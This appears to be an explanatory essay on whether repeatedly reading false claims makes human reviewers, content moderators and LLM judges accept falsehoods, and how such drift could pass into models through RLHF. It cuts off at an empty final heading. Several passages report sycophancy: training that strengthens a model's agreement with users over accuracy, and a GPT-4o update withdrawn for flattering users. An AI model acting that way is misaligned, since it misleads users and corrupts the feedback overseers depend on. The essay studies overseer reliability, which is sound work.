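# Does repeated exposure to false claims corrupt human and AI overseers?

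## Who are the overseers, and what would count as corrupting them?

Companies that build AI systems rely on paid human reviewers and on language models prompted to score text to tell good output from bad. An overseer is any person or model whose verdict on an AI system's output helps to train, test or restrict that system. Overseers read a lot of false and manipulative text, much of it repeated. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which they call the illusory truth effect. The worry is that repetition affects overseers in a similar way, so that they gradually let more falsehoods pass and the error spreads to the systems they review.

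### Who does the judging

Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Red-teamers provoke an AI system into bad behaviour to find its faults, so when the work goes well, they read a lot of bad output. Content moderators decide whether posts on a platform break its rules. Most of what they read is written by people rather than a model, but they have the longest exposure of any group, and journalists have reported that some came to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing.

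The jobs overlap. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work for the same pool of crowd workers. ConductAtlas, a site that compares AI companies' policies, reproduces the passage. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that workers may also rotate between labelling harmful content and ranking answers for the same vendors, though public sources rarely show how often this happens.

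Language models now do much of this work too. An LLM judge scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater, at a fraction of the cost. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists its uses as benchmarks, the collection of preference data, red-teaming, and the automatic quality checks that companies run in production. Such judges have a known tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, longer answers, and answers from their own model family. Models also do some of the attacking in red-teaming. Before it released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its own attacker models, alongside internal and external testing.

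### How a verdict reaches the system

Raters' verdicts influence a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect raters' comparisons of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer by predicting how raters would judge it. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. If an LLM judge supplies the comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback and is otherwise the same.

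Random mistakes by raters mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but a bias that many raters share does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how much such a bias can matter. Suppose raters are evenly split over a certain kind of answer, and then working conditions raise the preference for it by 15 percentage points among the raters who supply a fifth of the labels. The overall preference moves from 0.50 to 0.53, which the reward model turns into a score difference of about 0.12. The last stage of training then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. Hiring more raters under the same conditions does not reduce the bias, and checking whether raters agree with one another will not expose a bias they share.

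These figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured such a bias in real preference data. The two researchers also have a different cause in mind, distress, which they suspect leads raters to favour emotionally validating answers. But the calculation applies to any shared bias, including one caused by repeatedly reading the same falsehoods.

The evidence for the amplifying step is firmer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It proves that training makes a model more sycophantic exactly when agreeing answers tend to carry more weight under the reward than correcting ones, where an answer's weight rises exponentially with its reward score. The change is largest where the original model was split between agreeing and correcting, and close to zero where it already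 answered one way almost every time.

To see how often rewards favour agreement in this way, the researchers took questions in which the user expresses a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers drew several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever tendency the reward model's scores favour.

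In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The episode shows how a mild preference among reviewers can become an obvious trait in a product, although these users already liked agreeable answers and had not been corrupted by repetition.

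It also shows the other way verdicts matter, which is by informing the decision to release a model. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company overruled them because its automated evaluations looked good and the users in a small trial liked the model. Verdicts can also determine which safeguards a model ships with. Anthropic relied on its assessments of Claude Sonnet 5.5 when it chose to release the model with the same safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. A reviewer who has become too easy to satisfy could therefore do harm even if no model is trained on their verdicts.

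### How the worry reached AI safety

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, drew the field's attention to the human reviewer in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so developers will have to ask people a very large number of questions and train systems on the answers. Those answers will reflect people's limited knowledge, limited time and range of biases, and so will the systems trained on them. How bad this is depends on facts about people, which machine-learning experiments cannot supply.

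Much of their essay is about debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. They expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who gives up a bias once someone points it out would reach better answers than she could alone, but one who enjoys having the bias confirmed would be led further astray, because the debaters could win by confirming it. They suspected that debate works only if the judge's ability is above some minimum, and they did not know whether most people meet it. They proposed finding out through experiments in which people played every part, including the AI systems.

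Irving and Askell listed seven questions for social scientists, among them how good people are as judges by default, whether tests can identify the better ones, whether training helps, and whether teams do better than individuals. None of the questions is about whether judging changes the judge. They thought alignment might need tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions, and at that scale even a slow drift in each judge would matter. "The algorithms may change; humans will not," they wrote. They meant human nature in general, which is fair, but an individual rater may well be different in her third year on the job than in her first week.

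### Four changes that "corrupt" runs together

A rater who reads twenty times in a month that a certain painkiller is safe to combine with heavy drinking may change in four ways. Her belief about that particular claim may change, so that she starts to think it is true. She may grow lenient after weeks of marking answers down, and pass more of everything, including claims she has never seen before. She may lose discrimination, so that sound and dangerous medical advice look much alike to her. Or she may show deference, approving the answer while knowing the claim is false, because the user in the conversation was so sure of it or because the AI system pushed back when she objected.

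Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A correction can repair a false belief, while leniency calls for a stricter standard. Deference should shrink when the reviewer has nobody to please. A lost ability to tell true claims from false ones is the hardest to restore, because neither strictness nor independence gives a reviewer knowledge she lacks.

Researchers often can't tell from the labels alone which change has taken place. Shapira and colleagues point out that a rater may reward a sycophantic answer because she shares the user's misconception or because agreement seems kinder, and the label is the same either way. They conjecture that shared misconceptions matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Developers could test this by having someone else rate them.

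Philosophers and engineers dispute whether language models believe anything, so for an LLM judge, "belief" can only mean the verdict or probability the model gives when nothing in the conversation is pushing it towards one answer.

### Measuring leniency and discrimination

Signal detection theory separates how lenient a judge is from how well they can tell cases apart. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to people who label posts as violating or benign. In this model, a labeller forms an impression of how bad a post is and labels it violating if that impression exceeds a threshold. Labellers can make errors because their impressions are poor or because their threshold is in the wrong place.

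For judgments of truth, let H be the share of true claims that a reviewer accepts and F the share of false claims that she accepts. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Then:

- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer is guessing, and a higher d′ means she is better at telling true claims from false ones. A c of 0 means she leans towards neither accepting nor rejecting claims, and a negative c means she leans towards accepting them, whether or not they are true.

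| Reviewer | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| More lenient | 85% | 26% | 1.68 | −0.20 |
| Less discriminating | 74% | 26% | 1.29 | 0 |

The lenient reviewer now accepts 26% of false claims, up from 20%, although she can tell true from false as well as before. If she tightens her standard, she returns to her earlier performance. The less discriminating reviewer also accepts 26% of false claims, but to get back to 20% she would have to reject about a third of all true claims.

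Leniency is also easy to miss. On a test with equal numbers of true and false claims, the lenient reviewer's accuracy drops only from 80% to 79.5%. But in a queue of 1,000 claims of which 900 are false, which is closer to what a red-teamer reviews, the same reviewer accepts 234 false claims instead of 180.

*A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* (Batailler, Brannon and colleagues) reanalysed two experiments in which people judged both new headlines and headlines they had already seen. Prior exposure lowered c in both experiments, so people accepted familiar headlines more readily whether they were true or false. It also lowered d′ in one experiment and in the pooled data, but not in the other experiment. Repetition may therefore make people both more willing to accept headlines and worse at telling true ones from false ones, though the evidence for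 the first effect is more consistent.

A lower c has two possible explanations, as Batailler and colleagues note. The reviewer may have relaxed her threshold for accepting claims, or the claims may seem truer to her while her threshold stays the same. The formula cannot distinguish the two, but comparing repeated claims with new ones helps. If she accepts more of the repeated claims only, it is more likely that they seem truer to her, and if she accepts more of the new ones as well, she has probably become more lenient. A person's threshold may also vary by topic. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) treat people's tendency to accept claims that fit their views as separate from their overall threshold.

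The same measures work for language models. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports tests of interventions meant to make three smaller open-weight models less susceptible to misinformation. Most of them changed c more than they changed discrimination. In Llama-3.1-8B, several shifted c by around 0.3 and left discrimination almost unchanged, which means the model had become more likely to reject any claim, true or false. Counting only the falsehoods it rejected would have made its judgment appear to improve.

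Many experiments on repetition ask for ratings on a scale instead of a yes or no. Researchers summarise the results with an effect size called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. If repeated statements average 4.2 on a six-point scale, new ones average 4.0 and the spread is 1, g is about 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, but small effects can still matter. If every claim seemed truer by a fifth of a standard deviation and the threshold did not move, acceptance of falsehoods would rise from 20% to 26%, as in the table. This conversion assumes that the spread of ratings matches the spread of the reviewer's impressions, so the result is only a rough guide.

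### What exposure means for a model

A person who reads a claim keeps some trace of it afterward. Whether a language model does depends on whether the claim affects its weights or only its context. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same in every conversation until someone trains the model again. Reading a claim changes only the context, which is the text the model uses when it answers: the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and its own earlier replies.

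An LLM judge that assesses a thousand false claims, each in a separate session, is unchanged at the end. If it assesses them all in one long session, the earlier claims and verdicts are still in its context when it assesses the last one, and may affect its verdict. Starting a new session removes them unless the system saves some of the text and reloads it. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that stored memories of a user had in some cases made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

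When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, any bias in those verdicts can pass into the model's weights. Starting a new session will not remove that bias.

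## How much does repetition raise belief in people, and why?

### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino published the first experiment on the illusory truth effect in 1977. They gave people lists of plausible statements in three sessions, weeks apart, and asked them to rate how true each one was. Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials". In the second and third sessions, half of the statements were repeats and half were new. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports that ratings of the repeated statements rose from each session to the next, by as much for false statements as for true ones.

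Most experiments since then have separated the reading from the judging. In the exposure phase, participants read statements and usually do a small task, such as sorting them by topic or rating how interesting they are. In the test phase, which may follow at once or weeks later, they rate the truth of a list that mixes statements they have read with new ones. The illusory truth effect is the gap between the average ratings of the two groups of statements. Researchers pick statements that few participants could know to be true or false. They also vary which statements are repeated, so that each is old for some participants and new for others, and the gap cannot come from differences between the statements themselves.

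### The effect of one earlier reading

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimate an effect of g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. They excluded experiments that showed a statement several times before the test, so the estimate is for a single earlier reading.

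If ratings follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.37 means a repeated claim outscores a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. By the rough conversion in the previous section, a shift of that size would raise a reviewer's acceptance of false claims from 20% to about 32%. The 60% and 32% figures may both be too high for single claims, because some researchers, including Hassan and Barber, use the spread of participants' average ratings to calculate g. Averages vary less than individual ratings, and dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger g.

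The estimate also varies with the material and the timing:

| Kind of experiment | g | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| True statements | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 | 83 |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 | 81 |
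| Repeated word for word | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Reworded, same meaning | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |
| Test straight after exposure | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 | 135 |
| Test minutes to a day later | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 138 |
| Test two days to a week later | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.50 | 47 |
| Test more than a week later | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 41 |

The gap between headlines and standard statements remained after Ye and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies. They suggest two reasons. Researchers often don't select headlines for being hard to judge, and the look of a social media post may make readers more sceptical. Much of what red-teamers read is also recognisably false, so the headline figure may be a better guide to how repetition affects them.

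The effect did not differ to a statistically significant degree between true and false statements, or between exact and reworded repetition. The average for reworded repetition was high, but it comes from only 16 effect sizes, so it is unreliable. Still, there is no sign that rewording removes the effect. This matters for overseers because an AI system that repeats a false claim across many conversations will seldom phrase it the same way twice. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found a much smaller effect for claims phrased as questions than for assertions.

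The figures for delay show no clear trend, but they compare different studies with different tasks. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) followed the same people over time. Participants sorted 64 obscure statements by topic, then took tests immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. Each test mixed 16 of the old statements with 16 new ones, and no statement appeared in more than one test. On a seven-point scale, participants rated repeated statements 0.68 points truer than new ones in the immediate test, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. The analysis included 567 people, and it is better evidence on delay than the comparison across studies. Most of the effect of one reading was gone after a month, but a rater who sees the same claim every week never goes that long without seeing it.

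### How far to trust the estimate

Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, which inflates the average published effect. To check for this, researchers plot each result against its precision. If no results are missing, the imprecise ones scatter evenly on both sides of the average and the plot looks like an upside-down funnel. In Ye and colleagues' plot, most of the imprecise results sit on the high side. They corrected for this by estimating how much effect sizes grow as precision falls, then calculating what a perfectly precise study would find.

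The correction is less reliable when the true effect varies widely between experiments, as it does here. The variances Ye and colleagues report imply that true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. Some of this variation has known causes. For example, the effect tended to reverse when participants learned during the exposure phase that a statement was false. But all the design features the researchers coded together explain only about 37% of the variation between studies.

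Many papers also leave out figures that a meta-analysis needs. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, dropped a planned meta-analysis for this reason. Ye and colleagues filled the gaps with values from other studies, substituting standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effect sizes and correlations between old and new ratings for 282. The overall estimate stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 when they used lower or higher substitute values.

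The systematic map gives other reasons for caution. Of the 129 studies in it that reported a test of the overall effect, 124 found it. Even if the effect is real everywhere, studies of ordinary size should miss it more often than 5 times in 129, so some failures have probably gone unreported. Only 15 of the 93 articles included a preregistered study, in which the researchers filed their plan before collecting data. Ye and colleagues had some concern about bias in 139 of the 182 studies they examined, mostly because the studies were not preregistered, though the effects in those studies did not differ significantly from those in the rest.

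Even so, there is little doubt that the effect exists. The month-long study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before data collection began, and 85% of its participants rated repeated statements as truer on average than new ones. The size of the effect is less certain, especially outside the laboratory.

In the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the meta-analysis, a reviewer points out that the effect is larger when people judge a mixture of old and new claims than when every claim is a repeat. Familiarity may have its full effect only when people can compare familiar claims with new ones. Nearly all the experiments use mixed lists, and Hassan and Barber chose one partly because it makes the effect easier to detect. In response to the reviewers, Ye and colleagues separately analyzed the studies in which one group judged only repeated statements and another only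 new ones. These studies provided five effect sizes, with an average of 0.17 and an interval from −0.28 to 0.61. That is too little evidence to say whether repetition would still raise belief in overseers who see only familiar claims.

### Why repetition makes a claim seem truer

The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. If a rater has already read that a painkiller is safe to combine with heavy drinking, she reads and understands the sentence more easily the second time, and she faintly notices this ease. Over her life, claims that were easy to take in have more often been true than not, so she has learned to treat ease as a sign of truth. She therefore counts it as evidence for the claim, although it comes only from having read the sentence before.

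Some of the best evidence for this account comes from experiments without repetition. In those cited by Hassan and Barber, people rated statements as truer when they were in a readable typeface or in speech that was easy to understand. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants learned to associate ease with falsehood, and the effect of repetition reversed.

If fluency is the cause, the effect should fade as the ease fades, which is what the month-long study found. The effect should also weaken when people realise that a sentence feels easy because they have just read it. The same study fits poorly with this second prediction, because the effect was largest in the immediate test, when participants were most likely to remember the statements. *Judging fast and slow* (Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann, 2021) tested a third prediction, that people in a hurry would rely more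 on ease and so show a larger effect. In three experiments, time pressure did not increase the effect.

Referential theory, which Unkelbach and Rom proposed in 2017, explains the effect of repetition through links between ideas in memory. The words "painkiller", "safe" and "drinking" each call up things the rater already knows about. Reading the claim links these ideas, and reading it again strengthens the links. When she later judges the claim, its parts are already coherently linked in her memory, and she takes this coherence as a sign of truth.

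On this theory, a reworded claim should gain as much belief as an exact repeat, because it links the same ideas in the same way. A sentence that uses the same words to say something incompatible should gain none, and a claim that clashes with firm knowledge should gain little, because the new links conflict with the old ones. The results for rewording fit this theory, but they also fit the fluency account, since a familiar meaning is easier to grasp in any words. Hassan and Barber suggest that repeated statements are easy to process because their ideas are well connected, so the two accounts may describe the same process. Ye and colleagues say that their comparisons cannot settle the matter.

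Researchers can also study the cause by measuring how quickly people answer. In a diffusion model, a person who must answer "true" or "false" gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. Repetition could move her starting point closer to "true", so she needs less evidence to give that answer. It could make evidence for "true" build up faster. Or it could shorten the time she spends reading the sentence and pressing the key, which would speed up her answer without changing it. Each of these effects produces a different pattern of answers and response times.

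Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, fitted this model to the judgments of 75 people and found all three changes, each smaller after a week than after ten minutes. In a second experiment, 81 people read a new or repeated question and then judged a one-word answer to it. When the researchers modelled only the time spent on the answer, repetition no longer made evidence build up faster, but the bias towards "true" remained. The faster build-up returned when they included the time spent reading the question, which suggests that people start deciding before the answer appears.

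The criterion c does not settle whether people accept familiar claims because the claims seem truer or because people need less convincing. These results suggest that both happen, and the readiness to say "true" is the more consistent finding. But that readiness applied to repeated statements in particular, so it differs from general leniency.

Trusting repeated claims may also be sensible most of the time. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that believing a claim more after hearing it again improves accuracy when the source usually tells the truth. Red-teamers work with sources that usually don't, so the same habit will make their beliefs less accurate.

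### What further repetitions add

Overseers may see the same falsehood dozens of times, but few experiments repeat a statement that often. In 85% of the studies in the systematic map, participants saw each statement once in the exposure phase. Hassan and Barber ran two experiments with more repetitions. In the first, participants rated how interesting they found 50 trivia statements, each shown one, three, five, seven or nine times in random order. In the second, the statements appeared one, nine, 18 or 27 times. A week later, participants rated the truth of the old statements and an equal number of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

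| Times shown in the first session | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first showing added 0.62 points. The next eight together added 0.52, or about 0.07 each, and the 18 after that added only 0.09 in total, which was not statistically significant. Ratings followed the logarithm of the number of showings more closely than the number itself.

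This is mostly reassuring for someone who reviews falsehoods all day, because her belief in a claim should not keep rising in proportion to the number of times she reads it. But a single reading produced about half the total effect of 27 readings, so ordinary work would be enough to raise her belief.

The experiments differ from review work in several ways. Hassan and Barber used only true statements, to avoid leaving anyone with false beliefs. They relied on earlier findings that repetition raises belief in obscure true and false statements equally. Participants saw all the repetitions in a single session of about an hour, and the researchers suspect that bored, inattentive reading may have enlarged the effect. Many people also dropped out. Of the 151 who agreed to take part in the second experiment, 57 remained in the analysis.

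Repetition can also work against a claim. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who inserted the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty into a newspaper interview up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief. A red-teamer who expects manipulation may react similarly. In research on the mere exposure effect, liking rises until about 62 exposures and then declines. Truth ratings might also eventually decline, but 27 showings are too few to tell.

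### Implausible claims and prior knowledge

Researchers mostly choose statements that participants can't judge, so the average effect may be a poor guide to how much repetition raises belief in claims that a reviewer knows to be false or finds absurd. The findings on absurd claims look contradictory. Ye and colleagues note that repetition did not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements, while Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which it raised belief in statements such as "The earth is a perfect square".

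Part of the disagreement may arise because the same change in belief alters fewer people's answers when a claim is absurd. If repetition made every claim seem truer by a fifth of a standard deviation, a claim that 50% of readers accept would rise to 58%, but an absurd claim that 2% accept would rise only to about 3%. Most experiments are too small to detect that second increase, so repetition could appear to have no effect on absurd claims even if it affected all claims equally. Whether or not repetition makes absurd claims seem truer, a reviewer would seldom approve one because she had read it before.

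Researchers have disputed for longer whether repetition also raises belief in claims that contradict what a person knows. Early researchers assumed that people rely on familiarity only when they lack the relevant knowledge. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues tested this with statements on subjects that participants knew about, and found that repetition raised belief in these too. They then compared two models of how people combine knowledge with familiarity.

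In the knowledge-first model, a person searches her memory and answers correctly if she finds the relevant fact. If she doesn't find it, she relies on fluency (how easy the claim feels to process) or guesses. In the fluency-first model, she answers "true" straight away if the claim feels easy to process, and consults her knowledge only if it doesn't.

The models predict different kinds of damage to an overseer's judgment. Suppose a reviewer knows the relevant fact 40% of the time and otherwise says "true" half the time. She accepts 70% of new true claims and 30% of new false ones. Suppose repetition then adds a 10% chance that she says "true" because a claim feels easy to process. If knowledge comes first, this ease affects her only when she doesn't know the fact. She accepts 73% of repeated true claims and 33% of repeated false ones, and her ability to tell them apart, measured by d′, stays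 at about 1.05. If fluency comes first, ease sometimes overrides what she knows. She still accepts 73% of the true claims but accepts 37% of the false ones, and d′ falls to 0.94.

Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this result. The original knowledge-first model treated fluency and guessing as separate quantities, although no pattern of answers could tell them apart. It also assumed that people can use their knowledge as easily to reject a falsehood as to confirm a truth. Rejecting a falsehood is probably harder, because a person has to recall the right fact and then notice that the claim conflicts with it. The researchers corrected both problems and refitted the models to seven earlier sets of data. Neither model fitted clearly better, so the older experiments could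 not show which was right.

They then ran an experiment to distinguish the fluency-first model from the knowledge-first model. Repetition should raise acceptance of obvious falsehoods about as much as acceptance of other statements if fluency comes first, but barely at all if knowledge does. They had 198 people rate how interesting they found 60 statements and then judge 120 as true or false. Repetition increased acceptance by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model did not.

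In a second experiment, 126 students read a cue before each statement. Some cues supplied the relevant fact, and the others were irrelevant. For example, before judging whether a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, a student might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, but this time its predictions also differed significantly from the data. The helpful cues also did not reduce the effect of repetition, although one might expect them to if knowledge took priority.

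The newer evidence favours the knowledge-first model, though not decisively. That model may fit better partly because the researchers let it treat true and false statements differently, unlike the fluency-first versions they describe. Even in the researchers' own first experiment, repetition had a small effect on falsehoods that almost everyone could recognise.

Having the relevant fact in front of her seems to matter much more for a reviewer than whether she has read the claim before. Students separated true statements from false ones by 4.1 standard deviations after a relevant cue, compared with 2.2 after an irrelevant one. The effect of repetition in the same experiment was half a standard deviation for true statements and too small to detect reliably for false ones.

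## Do people who review false content for a living come to believe it?

The experiments described so far tested volunteers who read a few dozen statements. Content moderators read posts all day for months, and in 2019 journalists reported that some had come to believe false claims in the posts they reviewed.

### The reports about Facebook's moderators

*The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) describes a site in Phoenix, Arizona, where about 1,000 people moderated posts for Facebook. Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, the contractor that ran the site. They said that one man who checked other moderators' decisions walked the floor telling colleagues that the Earth is flat. A former moderator had begun to doubt parts of the Holocaust. Another had seen so many videos denying that 9/11 was a terrorist attack that he came to believe them. After the 2018 school shooting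 in Parkland, posts claimed that a student who survived it was too old to be at school, and some moderators started repeating the claim to one another.

The illusory truth effect could explain all of this, but so could several other things. Slate Star Codex's *In Mod We Trust* (2019), a blog post about Newton's report, suggests that any large workplace has one or two conspiracy enthusiasts and that a reporter will seek them out because they make a better story. If one adult in a hundred held such views before taking the job, a site of 1,000 people would have ten of them. This explanation fits the Parkland case less well, because the moderators were already in the job when the claims appeared. But many other people saw those claims too, and Newton had no comparison group to show whether moderators believed them more often than others did.

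The job also affected moderators in ways other than exposing them to false posts. Randy had developed post-traumatic stress disorder and an anxiety disorder. Quartz's *Facebook content moderators end up believing conspiracy theories spread on the platform* cites the psychologist Jan-Willem van Prooijen, who argues that anxiety and uncertainty contribute to belief in conspiracy theories. Moderators also heard the theories from colleagues, at least one of whom tried to convert others, and some spent working hours looking the theories up online. Any of these could lead a person to believe a theory after seeing only one post about it.

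It is also unclear how much of this material the moderators saw. They made up to 400 decisions a day, but one employee told Newton that most posts were mild. He said this with his boss beside him, on a visit that Facebook had arranged. To find out whether reading false claims makes moderators believe them, researchers have to control which claims the moderators read.

### An experiment with professional moderators

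*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on moderators at TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators to technology firms and employed several of the researchers. The 199 moderators who completed the first experiment worked mainly in India and the Philippines, had been in the job for at least three months, and took part during their shifts.

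The researchers collected 48 headlines about COVID-19, 24 true ones from mainstream news outlets and 24 false ones from fact-checking sites. Each moderator first rated how interesting they found 16 randomly selected headlines, eight true and eight false. After completing some questionnaires, the moderator rated the accuracy of all 48 on a scale from 1 to 6.

Moderators rated repeated headlines 0.10 points more accurate than new ones (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15). If ratings above the middle of the scale count as "true", they rated 48.5% of repeated headlines true, compared with 45.3% of new ones.

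The paper's abstract describes this as a 7.1% increase in belief after exposure to false claims, but that figure is relative. The absolute increase is 3.2 percentage points, which is 7.1% of 45.3. It is also an average over true and false headlines, although the abstract mentions only false ones. By the rough conversion used earlier, a shift of this size would raise a reviewer's acceptance of false claims from 20% to about 22%. If she had already seen all 900 false claims in a queue, she would pass about 20 more of them.

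Repetition did not measurably change how well the moderators told true headlines from false ones. On average, they rated true headlines 0.66 points higher than false ones, and repetition changed that gap by −0.03 points (interval −0.13 to 0.07), so the gap may have shrunk by up to a fifth. The moderators did become more willing to accept headlines they had already seen, whether true or false.

The experiment could not have detected general leniency, because it compared each moderator's ratings of repeated headlines with the same person's ratings of new ones. If months of moderation had already made someone more lenient, both sets of ratings would be higher and the difference between them would stay the same. To find such a change, researchers would have to follow moderators from their first week, or compare new recruits with similar people who had done the job for years.

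### Rating accuracy first

Lin and colleagues then tested whether people would resist the effect if they judged a headline's accuracy when they first read it. They recruited members of the general public, 997 in India and 1,184 in the Philippines, and later another 239 TaskUs moderators. About half of each sample, chosen at random, rated the first 16 headlines for interest, as before, and the rest rated them for accuracy. Everyone then rated all 48 for accuracy.

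The table shows how much more accurate people rated repeated false headlines than new false ones, in points on the six-point scale. The last figure for moderators is the first group's effect minus 0.15, the difference between the two groups.

| Sample | After rating interest | After rating accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| India, general population | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Philippines, general population | +0.12 | −0.05 |
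| TaskUs moderators, second experiment | +0.09 | about −0.06 |

Repetition affected moderators about as much as it affected the general population. Their training and experience had not protected them, and the job had not made them noticeably more susceptible.

Rating accuracy first removed the effect in all three samples. It may even have reversed the effect, since the figures are slightly negative, but only the Philippine figure is clearly below zero, and the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

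The result for moderators is the least certain of the three. The interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −0.28 to −0.02, so the benefit could be large or close to nothing. Fifty of the 289 recruits dropped out, and the survey software did not record which group they were in. The result held in the checks Lin and colleagues ran for this problem. Among moderators who rated interest first, the effect of repetition on true and false headlines combined was weaker than in the first experiment, at 0.06 points with an interval from −0.01 to 0.12. The evidence that repetition affects moderators at all therefore depends mostly on the first experiment and on the false headlines in the second.

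The protection may arise because people who consider whether a headline is true notice its flaws and remember them. Or they may remember the rating they gave and repeat it, since both ratings used the same scale and were made close together in time. In that case, someone who wrongly rated a false headline as accurate would not be protected, because they would repeat the mistake in the later rating.

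### How close this comes to real review work

Participants saw each headline only once before the test, whereas a moderator may see a popular falsehood dozens of times. In Hassan and Barber's experiments, one reading produced about half the effect of 27 readings. If moderators respond similarly, heavy repetition might double the 3.2-point increase to six or seven points.

The test also took place on the same day as the first reading. In the month-long study by Henderson and colleagues, the effect fell by more than half within a week, so the TaskUs figure is probably too high for claims that a moderator sees once, though it may be too low for claims that a moderator sees repeatedly.

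The topic also matters. Many moderators probably knew something about COVID-19, and they judged more than half of the new headlines false. People who rate AI systems often read claims on technical subjects they know little about. These claims are more like the obscure statements used in laboratory studies. Ye and colleagues found an average effect more than twice as large for such statements as for headlines.

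The difference in task is the hardest to assess. The first group's task was artificial, since nobody pays moderators to say how interesting a post is. But moderators are not usually asked whether a post is true either. They decide whether it breaks a rule, and Quartz notes that in 2019 Facebook's rules did not prohibit false claims in general. A moderator could correctly leave up a post saying that the Earth is flat without considering whether it is. Cognizant scored its moderators on "accuracy", but Newton explains that this meant how often Facebook's staff agreed with their decisions, so the score would not reveal a drift shared by moderators and staff.

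The protection that Lin and colleagues found may therefore depend on the rater's job. Raters who check an AI system's answers for factual errors are already judging accuracy, as the protected group did. Raters who score answers for tone or helpfulness, or check them for content policy violations, are closer to the group that rated how interesting the claims were.

### Does asking for a verdict spread the claim?

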